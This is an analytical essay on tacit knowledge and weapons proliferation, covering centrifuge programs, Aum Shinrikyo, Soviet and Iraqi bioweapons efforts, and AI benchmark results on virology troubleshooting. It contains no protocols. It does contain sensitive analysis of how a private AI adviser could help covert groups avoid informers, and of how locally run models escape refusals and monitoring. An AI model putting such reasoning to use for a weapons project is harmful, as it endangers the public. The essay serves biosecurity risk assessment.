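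The centrifuge design initially spread much more through personal contact. The Soviet Union perfected the basic design in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. In 1956, these prisoners went home with the main principles in their heads. The design reached three more countries through them in 1957, when American intelligence officers interviewed one former prisoner, West Germany hired two, and Dutch engineers talked at length with one at a conference.

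In 1958 the United States hired a former prisoner to reproduce the Soviet machine, and by 1960 it had released his reports to the public. The design, which had previously spread through conversation, was now available in writing. Programs then appeared in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them started from those reports.

Some other technologies remained harder to copy after their makers had published. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the papers of the Berkeley group that invented it. They needed one of the inventor's students, and a leading physicist in Washington hired one to make sure of success. The centrifuge reports may have been easier to build from because their writer had just rebuilt the machine in an unfamiliar laboratory and had met many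 of the problems a newcomer would have. That explanation is a guess, but it fits Collins's view that much tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been.

The two fastest teams are poor examples of working without teachers, because the American engineers had an experienced builder in their own country and the United States transferred the technology to Britain in 1960. Australia is a better example. Nearly all twenty countries eventually succeeded. The exception was Libya, which could not organize a stable program. Fourteen of the twenty did without help, but because the sample is mostly successes, that share does not measure how often countries trying alone would succeed.

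Kemp also found that foreign help was often bad. A. Q. Khan took drawings of an advanced centrifuge from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, but they were incomplete and the machine was very hard to make. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster by developing a simpler design itself. Khan's later customers received the same troublesome design. Only Iraq and South Africa seem to have had help that was both sound and early enough to matter, and both got it from experienced German engineers.

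In the chapter, Kemp warns that competent foreign consultants can accelerate a program, especially with hands-on guidance, but argues that most countries can succeed without them.

Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a capable state from making basic centrifuges. Seventeen of the twenty countries started with simple machines that these controls do not effectively cover. Governments can also ban the sale of ordinary goods to a suspected weapons program, but only after they discover it. The United States learned about the Soviet centrifuge plants about 34 years after the first large one opened. Kemp recommends that governments do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

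Kemp would still keep some export controls. He thinks they help limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and can add to the difficulties of badly organized states, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins notes that controls also force countries to develop the technology themselves and spend time troubleshooting. Export controls can therefore delay a country partly by cutting it off from people who have already solved the same technical problems.

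### The case for outside help

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, argues that a state's ability to produce nuclear weapons often depends on help from a more advanced nuclear state. Suppliers can provide proven designs, reduce trial and error, lower costs, and help a country finish before others can pressure it to stop. Kroenig tested the argument using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. In the main analysis, countries that had received what Kroenig calls sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons at any given time as otherwise similar countries. Among countries that already had a weapons program, recipients were a little over four times as likely to acquire them as non-recipients.

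Kroenig's main cases are Israel, China and Pakistan. France built nuclear facilities for Israel, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied parts for plants. China later sent its own technicians to Pakistan, where they stayed until an enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig contrasts these cases with Egypt, which looked for a supplier for decades, was repeatedly refused, and still has no bomb.

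Egypt is a weaker contrast than it looks, because Kroenig lists it as a recipient of sensitive assistance, for French help that began in 1980. Only three of the twelve recipients on his list had nuclear weapons by 2000, and a fourth, North Korea, tested one in 2006. Six of the nine countries that acquired the bomb by 2000 did so without sensitive assistance. Help evidently improved a country's chances, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the estimate depends on just nine successes.

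Suppliers may also have chosen countries that were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig dealt with this by comparing recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, and the estimated effect of assistance became larger. But countries that match in all these ways can still differ in how badly their leaders want a bomb.

The bigger difficulty for the mentorship question is Kroenig's definition of help. Sensitive assistance includes supplying weapons-grade material and building whole plants, so a country could benefit without learning much. The definition also leaves out scientific exchanges, a common way of teaching. The study is therefore good evidence that imports matter, but it cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effect of supplying material and plants.

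Kemp and Kroenig also measured different achievements. Kemp asked whether countries could make a working centrifuge, and Kroenig asked whether they ended up with a weapon. A country might teach itself to make a centrifuge and still need help, money or political will to get a weapon. They disagree directly about what information is public. Kroenig wrote that designs for enrichment plants were not public, while Kemp holds that essentially all the design information needed for a basic centrifuge has been published.

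Pakistan is cited on both sides of the debate because it received several kinds of help. Kroenig points to the visiting Chinese technicians, and Kemp to the stolen drawings that probably slowed the program. Both accounts can be right if visits from skilled people helped more than documents did. North Korea is also a mixed case. It received centrifuge technology from Pakistan, but researchers told MIT News in 2013 that its program no longer depended on foreign suppliers.

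It is less clear how far Kemp's results apply to poor countries. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* includes an official American forecast that countries with little technology, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced state. Kemp's average is much shorter, but many of the countries in it, including Sweden, Italy and Japan, already had strong industries. Kemp argues that better tools, computers and published research have since brought basic centrifuges within reach of many or most developing countries. This is plausible, but it extends beyond what most of the historical cases cover.

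Dennis takes a position between the two, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons program but will probably make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Kemp's evidence suggests that the delay could be short for one well-documented machine in a state with competent engineers.

### A lone attacker who taught himself

Even the smallest centrifuge team had trained engineers and a government behind it, and Kemp accepts that the work may be beyond loosely organized terrorist groups. Brent and McKelvey (2025) extend the argument to individuals in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the policy research organization RAND. They think safety assessments of AI models underestimate the danger because the assessments rely on inadequate tests and assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge.

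Brent and McKelvey start from the definition of tacit knowledge, under which a skill stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They propose dividing what people call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking whether an AI model can describe each one. If it can, assessors should no longer count that capability as a barrier just because a novice lacks experience.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed central Oslo in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) recounts that Breivik had no formal scientific training or apprenticeship, relied heavily on what he found online, and carried the project from the first idea to the attack. He had to choose between alternatives, work within practical limits and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, so following instructions was not enough. Brent and McKelvey consider this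 work more complicated than much of the laboratory work that people assume a novice could never manage.

They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task involving a virus, and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide motivated users. They call for tests that cover every element of a successful project, but accept that better tests alone may not be enough.

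Breivik's case shows that a lone amateur can do difficult and dangerous technical work without a teacher. It does not show how often amateurs succeed, because Brent and McKelvey start from one success and the people who gave up are missing from the record. The details of his work come largely from his own writings, which he addressed to sympathizers, so he had reason to exaggerate his skill.

The case is also poor evidence that instructions are enough. Breivik succeeded partly because he kept diagnosing his own failures, which is what a mentor would have helped him do. His case shows that a persistent person can sometimes do this without one. An AI model that made diagnosis quicker might therefore help a less persistent person more than another manual would.

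A builder who succeeds at one complicated task may still fail at another with fewer steps. Difficulty depends partly on whether the builder can see mistakes as they happen, so a long procedure with obvious errors can be easier for a beginner than a short one in which failure looks like success. Brent and McKelvey compare chemistry with biology by how complicated the operations are, which is only part of what makes them hard to learn alone.

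The definition is also a problem because a reader may be unable to perform a skill even after someone has put it into words, as with Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle. A model's ability to describe a skill is therefore good evidence against a barrier of merely unwritten facts, but much weaker evidence against a barrier of manual skill or judgment. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, which is otherwise sympathetic, asks whether AI really lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy."

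The test of the models has a related limit, since Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers but did not observe beginners trying to use them. Those models are now two years old, and current ones should give better advice, but beginners would still have to apply it successfully. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), written before the RAND paper, makes the kind of assessment that the RAND paper disputes. It found the existing research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. But if the research was that weak, it could not provide much reassurance either.

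Brent and McKelvey are most convincing when they object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier that needs no examination. Anyone who cites tacit knowledge as a barrier should be able to explain which skill a novice lacks and why the novice could not learn it in the time available.

### How hard each laboratory skill is to learn

SecureBio's scientists tried to answer part of that question in October 2026. Jia and colleagues placed laboratory skills on a scale from routine execution, which people learn by following written instructions and practicing, to expert judgment. They give these rough learning times:

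| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues treat basic laboratory skill as a weak barrier and expert judgment as a real one. They complain that critics call both "tacit knowledge", which makes the easy skills seem as hard as the difficult ones.

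At the bottom of the scale, supervision shortens the time needed to learn manual techniques from weeks to days, but it does not determine whether a person eventually learns them. Some participants in the 2025 trial with laboratory novices grew cells without a mentor, which is consistent with this. At the top of the scale, a lone learner may never encounter a wide enough range of failures to develop judgment.

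Someone who could cause harm by repeating a well-documented procedure that tolerates mistakes would need only the first few skills in the table. Changing the procedure, moving it to a new setting or scaling it up would require the last two. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. If they are right, a lack of mentors protects the public mainly against more ambitious projects, and governments should not count on inexperience to prevent the simplest ones.

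A routine task can turn into an advanced one without warning, as happened in many of the cancer replications and at the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. Both examples probably exaggerate the problem for basic procedures, since one involved new research and the other industrial production. But a beginner who can handle every ordinary failure may still get stuck on an unusual one.

The skill a procedure requires depends on how often it fails for unusual reasons. Most people with basic competence will finish a procedure that rarely fails this way, but most will need expert judgment or luck if such failures are common. Even a low success rate could be dangerous when many people try and one success would cause great harm.

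### When people can teach themselves

The centrifuge engineers had almost ideal conditions for learning alone. They had salaries and workshops, and could build another machine when one broke. They also had a definite problem to investigate when a machine did not run properly. A builder with many tries can succeed despite being bad at diagnosis, according to the formula for repeated attempts, and these teams were made up of trained engineers who had months or years to try.

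The early history of the Livermore laboratory shows that designers learn slowly when they can make few attempts. The United States founded it in 1952 as a second center for designing nuclear weapons, with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Dennis reports that its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. Livermore's designers had made the task harder by trying unfamiliar materials and methods. But each test was also a major undertaking, so they could not correct their mistakes as quickly as engineers in a workshop.

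People learn from repetition only when they can tell from the results which attempts were better. An amateur fusion builder who misreads a neutron counter, for example, may keep refining a machine that produces no fusion.

Danger and the need for secrecy can also cut the process short, although they did not stop Breivik. Someone in his position could not practice as freely as a state engineer or a hobbyist, or safely ask a colleague for a second opinion.

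Self-teaching works best when attempts are inexpensive, safe and frequent, failures are easy to recognize, and nothing forces the learner to stop early. Most of the successful centrifuge programs came close to meeting these conditions. The further a project is from them, the more a builder gains from someone who can explain a failure after one attempt rather than many.

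## Organization, secrecy and materials as barriers

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had some of the centrifuge engineers' advantages, including money, educated members and several years to work, but most of its weapons projects failed. Several state programs with much better scientists also achieved far less than their budgets would suggest.

### Aum Shinrikyo

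Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, who came to predict an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After this defeat, Asahara seems to have decided to bring about the apocalypse himself.

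Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* estimates that Aum spent about $10 million on biological weapons over six years. The program's head had doctoral training in biology, and another senior member was a physician. The sect attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, but as far as anyone knows, they harmed nobody. Its chemical program killed about 20 people and injured thousands in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995.

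Much of what outsiders know about these programs comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. The interviews began in 2008, long after the events, and the team warned that even a retrospective account has gaps. Bleek's article is not an independent check because Bleek worked on the early stages of the study.

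Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same leader, funds and need for secrecy, so bad organization can't be the whole reason the biological work failed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that the biological work needed "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists were on familiar ground and could follow written instructions. If he is right, the chemists could rely on explicit knowledge and their ordinary training in a way the biologists couldn't. But the head of the biological program had also trained in the wrong specialty, and the chemical program could buy much of what it needed on the open market. We can't tell from a single group which of these differences mattered most.

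Danzig and colleagues observe that Aum's hierarchy made programs easy to start and fund, but gave control to some people who were badly placed to judge the work (reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). CNAS adds that these leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The sect sprayed one supposedly deadly toxin from trucks even after a member had fallen into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and shown no sign of poisoning.

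People have to admit that an attempt failed before they can look for the cause, and Aum's leaders had reasons not to admit it. Asahara eventually settled on an explanation that avoided embarrassing anyone in the group. Bleek reports that he decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The sect was also in a hurry and easily distracted. It expanded its biological work without evidence that the earlier stages had succeeded. Several members traveled to an archive in Serbia to research Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. When one biological project failed, Aum turned to another and gave up much of what it had learned. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that groups and states that switch in this way largely start from scratch, because experience with one organism helps little with the next.

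Occasional or merely expected police action repeatedly disrupted Aum's weapons programs, and the expectation did more damage than the action itself. In the fall of 1990, officers arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. These disruptions occurred even though Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit "remarkably lax" and no Japanese law at the time specifically banned making poison gas.

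Analysts disagree about how reassuring Aum Shinrikyo's failure is. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took the fact that the group failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged. Bleek agrees that they are harder to make than most portrayals suggest, and thinks several further obstacles would have stopped Aum if it had overcome the first. But Bleek also attributes much of the failure to bungling, which a later group might avoid.

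Danzig was the least reassured. Fox News reports that he compared such attempts to Russian roulette, in which a group can keep firing blanks until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." Aum carried out its sarin attacks after years of accidents and failures, so these were a poor guide to what it would eventually manage. The same could have been true of its biological work, though nothing in the record suggests that the sect was close to succeeding.

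### State programs with better scientists

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes Aum's biological staff as novices, with a general education in the subject but no practical expertise in the work. They might have failed under a better leader too. State programs are a fairer test of organization because they employed trained specialists. The book gives these figures for biological programs:

| Program | Duration | Spending | Staff | Result |
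|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Included experts | Several older types of weapon, little from newer research |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | Included experts | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Mostly specialists new to weapons work | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Mostly specialists new to weapons work | Poisons for assassination |
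| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Novices | Nothing that worked |

The two programs with the most money and experience did best, so money and experience clearly mattered. But they don't explain why the Soviet Union got so little from its newer research, or why Iraq's specialists did so badly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons*, the article that preceded the book, that intangible factors held back both large and small programs, and that they held back covert ones most because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. In the book, these factors include how a program divides its work, how managers treat mistakes, and how much politicians interfere.

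Organization matters because weapons work needs more kinds of expertise than one person has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. The scientist first said that of course they could. When asked to go through the work stage by stage, he kept adding things they would have to know, including a range of expertise that would require a team, and concluded, "I guess it's not that simple". American veterans reacted the same way. The interviewer's skepticism may have nudged them toward the second answer, but their first reaction also shows how easily experts forget what they had to learn from colleagues.

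According to the book, the specialists in such a team have to go back and forth between stages, because a problem at a later stage may require a change at an earlier one. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that ran much of the Soviet program from the 1970s, made this difficult. The program was illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, and to limit how much any one person knew, the authorities chose not to create direct links between its parts. People who inherited a process that didn't work therefore couldn't easily consult its designers. The book blames this policy for many of the program's troubles in moving from laboratory work to production. When the designers came to the plant in Kazakhstan and worked beside its staff, they were making up for this lack of direct contact.

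In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) list rigid central planning, shortages and political interference as problems alongside secrecy. Under these pressures, Soviet staff concentrated on following the "correct" procedure, and some faked results. Scientists who are judged on following a procedure have little reason to report that it is wrong.

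The Soviet program still produced weapons material on an enormous scale. Eden and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of tons of one agent. The figure comes from a newspaper report on a defector's warnings, so it may be too high, but a much smaller amount would still have been dangerous. Compartmentalization seems to have done more harm to the newer research, which, according to the book, never got beyond an exploratory stage, plausibly because people doing unfamiliar work have more to ask each other. But the newer projects were also harder and might have failed in an open laboratory.

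The American program was poorly coordinated even though it had no treaty violation to hide. About a dozen agencies had a say in it and disagreed about its purpose, and the government gave it low priority and reorganized it several times. Ordinary bureaucracy can evidently keep a program from connecting its experts.

In Iraq the main problem was pressure from above. The biological program had only about a hundred people, which should have made it easier to coordinate than the Soviet one. But the book describes leaders who set goals the scientists could not meet, chose people for loyalty over competence, and pushed staff to skip stages to get results sooner. They punished failure severely, so staff reported false successes. These practices damage learning because skipping a stage removes a chance to catch a mistake early, and a false report leads colleagues to build on something that doesn't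 work.

Iraq's nuclear program had similar trouble. Eden and colleagues describe a study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, which found that frightened scientists and officials in Iraq and Libya gave their dictators unrealistic timetables and progress reports. This may help explain why Libya left centrifuges in their crates. It is hard to say how much better the same scientists would have done under other managers, because the regimes that punished failure also chose the staff, budgets and deadlines.

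### How secrecy obstructs troubleshooting

Secrecy from outsiders and secrecy between colleagues cause different problems. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle did the key work themselves, down to driving the trucks. They could talk to each other, but had only their own skills to draw on. Keeping the work among the leaders protected the secret but shut out people who might have been more competent, a tradeoff that Danzig and colleagues say other groups will face too. Biopreparat had plenty of experts, but they were not free to talk to each other. A large secret project can avoid this second problem. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos was closed to the outside world, but Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among its scientists.

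A secret group that asks an outsider why something failed has to disguise the question, but the details it hides to avoid suspicion may be the ones the outsider needs to diagnose the failure. A covert experimenter who can't post photographs and full data, as fusor hobbyists do, gets a vaguer answer and can't easily ask follow-up questions.

Comparing results is equally difficult. Bissell's laboratory and Genentech found the source of their disagreement by exchanging cells and gels. A secret group has no other laboratory to exchange anything with, and may not find out whether its results are unusual. Inside a compartmented program, two laboratories in neighboring cities may be working on the same problem for the same government without knowing about each other.

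Reporting failure is also riskier in a group like Aum than in a university, where a researcher who admits that an experiment didn't work may lose some time and pride. Aum isolated or killed dissidents, and a member who knew about its crimes could not simply resign. Someone in that position may tell superiors what they want to hear, and then nobody looks for the cause of the failure.

Secret work also tends to stop and start. If experimenters have to hide their papers and equipment in a hurry, they may lose track of small changes that they never wrote down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book proposes taking advantage of this, since international inspections could set a covert program back even if they never caught anyone, and fear of informers might lead it to split up its teams. Aum's reaction to the arrests of 1990 supports the idea, though it is one case, and a calmer group might have kept working.

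Secrecy also makes speed more important, because a longer project is easier to discover. The CNAS study's rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. These are rough judgments, and Aum took much longer than they suggest.

### When materials are the limit

Some projects fail for lack of materials, regardless of what the people involved know or who advises them. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. They require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can collect enough of either from nature. Making these fissile materials takes expensive, specialized plants that are hard to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that a nuclear program therefore has to overcome barriers of both materials and knowledge, whereas in biology the main barrier is knowledge, because most of the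 equipment has ordinary commercial uses.

Aum was rich for a violent group, but its pursuit of nuclear weapons got little further than buying land in Australia to look for uranium.

A small group has no realistic way to make its own material, but a country that can build its own centrifuges, as most of those in Kemp's study did, can eventually do so with enough engineering, money and time.

A supplier that keeps good records may deter a group that needs secrecy, even if the supplier refuses no one. Bleek thinks Aum avoided legitimate suppliers for its biological work because it feared that investigators could trace an order back to the group after an attack.

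### What a private adviser would change

Danzig and colleagues describe how Aum's leaders had to choose between keeping their secret and finding people who knew more than they did. A capable AI model could weaken this tradeoff by giving a group some of that expertise without anyone else learning about the project. The model might also cover several specialties, so the group would need to recruit and keep together fewer experts.

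Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a project has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then about 40 percent with ten people and 14 percent with three. A model that replaced seven advisers among the ten would therefore cut the risk by almost two-thirds. It would not replace people whom the group needed for their labor, money or access to equipment.

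The questions would probably improve as well. The Livermore designers held back requests for fear of looking foolish, and a covert group has much stronger reasons to hold back. A user who isn't worried about being reported can describe a failure in full and ask about it repeatedly. Privacy depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, check for misuse and keep records, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids all of that. In that case, making covert groups afraid of informers would also be less effective, because fewer people would be in a position to inform.

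An AI adviser cannot supply fissile material or build the plants that make it. It is less clear whether one could overcome bad management. In principle, Asahara could have bypassed his flatterers and asked a model whether his subordinates' claims were plausible. But he would have had to want the answer, and the model would have had only the same false reports to work from. In a program like Iraq's, a scientist might privately learn from a model why an experiment had failed and still be too frightened to tell anyone.

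A person working alone has no superior to please and no team to coordinate, so they would mostly avoid the organizational failures that held back Aum and Iraq. They would still have to find the materials and do all the work themselves. A private adviser would probably help a small, well-run group that lacked expertise more than a group like Aum, whose leaders ignored the evidence they already had.

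## Which parts of a mentor's job AI models now do

Mentors answer questions, adapt a plan to the learner's circumstances, spot mistakes early, and work out from notes or a photograph why an attempt failed. They demonstrate manual skills, remember what the learner tried last month, and sometimes do part of the work themselves. A model may do some of these jobs very well and be no help with others.

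Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says one reason to take the risk from advanced models seriously is that they can give real-time help, which a website can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of a model it released in September, hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for novices who want to create a known biological threat is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Four of the tests in the card try to measure how much of this tacit knowledge and troubleshooting help a model can supply.

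### Answering questions

The best known of the four is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to SecureBio, the test covers methods that could be used for good or bad ends, but leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

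All-or-nothing scoring produces low marks. Guessing rarely works, since there are 16 ways to mark four statements true or false and 1,024 ways to mark ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged about 22 percent, but they probably judged most of the individual statements correctly. Suppose that every question has six statements and that a person judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of full credit is *q*^6, so a score of 22 percent corresponds to a *q* of about 78 percent, and a score of 61 percent to about 92 percent. In this simplified picture, a model that scores almost three times as high as the experts makes a bit more than a third as many errors, which doesn't mean that it knows three times as much.

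In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the specialist virologists, who had answered questions in their own fields. Many people took this as a turning point, and newer models have since scored much higher. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52 percent for an early version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent that summer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 61 percent for OpenAI's November model, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra.

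GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 percent on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder to use, so clues in the wording probably don't explain much of its success. But it did worse than earlier models on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of very specialized knowledge, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in its biological ability.

Comparisons with individual experts are less exact than they look. SecureBio often gave an expert only some of the questions, so one person's score may depend on a handful of answers. Testers also score refusals differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent, or 63 percent if refusals count as correct answers, while SecureBio excludes refused questions. Current models still answer such questions much better than the average specialist, whichever of these methods testers use.

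### Finding the mistake

In two of OpenAI's other tests, a model has to work out what went wrong without a list of possible answers. For ProtocolQA, the question writers put glaring errors into published protocols and described the laboratory result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI built the other, TroubleshootingBench, to be harder to answer from memory. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication, and then invented realistic mistakes and the failures that would follow.

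The fourth test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Its writers wanted questions that people could answer only by trying the protocol or knowing others in the field.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct | Expert comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48% | 63% | 36% |
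| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% | 90% | 80% |

For the first three tests, the expert figure is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the last, it is the score a group of experts gets by giving the majority's answer to each question.

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts on protocols that had never been online but lost to them on well-known published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were just reciting its training data. Its scores on the two open-ended tests were fairly similar, though. Most of the difference came from the experts, who did much better on ProtocolQA, the test with published protocols, possibly because they could easily spot glaring errors in familiar procedures. The panels were also small, with 19 scientists for one test and 12 for the other.

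Progress on ProtocolQA seems to have stalled, since an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had already scored about 44 percent. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that models with search and coding tools could increasingly automate parts of the planning. The two organizations used different questions, and a model can easily score above experts on one set and below them on another.

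The tacit-knowledge test is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra refused many of its questions. The two scores in the table imply that it refused about 16 of the 60 and correctly answered about 38 (86 percent) of the remaining 44. If a model can answer such a question in words, the knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense, because nobody had told the learner. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence that models now have a lot of relational tacit knowledge, but they have little bearing on skills that people can't put into words.

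OpenAI thinks two of the four tests, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test, may be nearly saturated, and it is considering retiring them. It treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help creating a known threat, but calls this a precaution and accepts that laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

### Reading notes and pictures

Some questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image, so the scores partly reflect how well a model interprets what a microscope or an instrument shows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could learn to recognize healthy-looking cells. The high scores weaken that objection, but someone chose each image to suit a question. A learner's own photograph may be blurred, badly lit or of the wrong thing.

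OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out a similar gap: everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and tests built around pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. The paper introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Mentors spend much of their time looking at this kind of data, so results on it are a better guide to how well a model can diagnose problems than results on published figures.

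### Planning the work

The evidence on planning comes mostly from experts' impressions. Three scientists at SecureBio, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with two early versions of GPT-5.5. They judged the model's experimental plans comparable to real postdoctoral projects. In one case, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched a study that scientists had carried out but not published, so it couldn't have copied the plan from a paper.

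The people in these conversations already knew how to describe a research problem and recognize a good plan. SecureBio's experts tried GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave even experts meaningful help, but that people still had to make up for its limits in "judgement and perspective". The impressions also provide little evidence about adapting a plan to an unfamiliar workshop or laboratory, which Jia and colleagues think takes a person months or years to learn. A model can suggest a substitute for equipment the user doesn't have, but somebody has to find out whether it works.

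### Learning from results

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a test of whether a model can follow an experiment through several rounds, rather than only answer questions about it. OpenAI ran the test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 tried to improve a standard cloning procedure, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria that copy them. The model proposed eight to ten variations per round. Scientists carried them out and counted the bacterial colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists asked clarifying questions but contributed no ideas of their own.

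The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA. The model had added two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. Adding either protein alone made the procedure worse than the original.

But the 79-fold figure greatly overstates how much GPT-5 gained from feedback. Most of the improvement came from the step that gets DNA into the bacteria, where the best change increased the yield 36-fold. GPT-5 proposed 13 versions of that step, and the scientists picked the best one without giving GPT-5 a chance to revise them. The step that GPT-5 did revise, over five rounds using earlier results, improved only 2.6-fold. Its best version came from the fifth round, which is some evidence that the feedback helped.

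Chance also affected the search. The scientists measured each variation only once during the main rounds, and many of the variations that seemed best did less well when retested. One lucky result could therefore send the next round in the wrong direction. OpenAI reported no comparison with human scientists, or with random changes, over the same number of attempts, so it is hard to tell how much better GPT-5 did than an experienced biologist would have.

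The task was also easier than much of what mentors do. The procedure already worked, each cycle took a day or two, and the number of colonies gave a clear measure of success. The prompts gave the model the best results, but mentors often have to learn from very poor ones. The project shows that a model can use laboratory results to choose its next experiments, but it didn't test whether a model can explain why something failed.

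### Hands and memory

Language models can't perform the hand movements they describe. In the cloning project, people did the bench work for the entire search. The partners then tried a robot that carries out protocols written in plain English. It reproduced most of the relative improvement from one of GPT-5's early variations, about 2.1-fold compared with 2.4-fold by hand, but produced roughly a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did. OpenAI suggests improving the robot's liquid handling, temperature control, and imitation of the subtleties of handling cells. A tenfold loss hardly matters if the experimenter needs only one colony, but it could cause a procedure that barely works for skilled scientists to fail.

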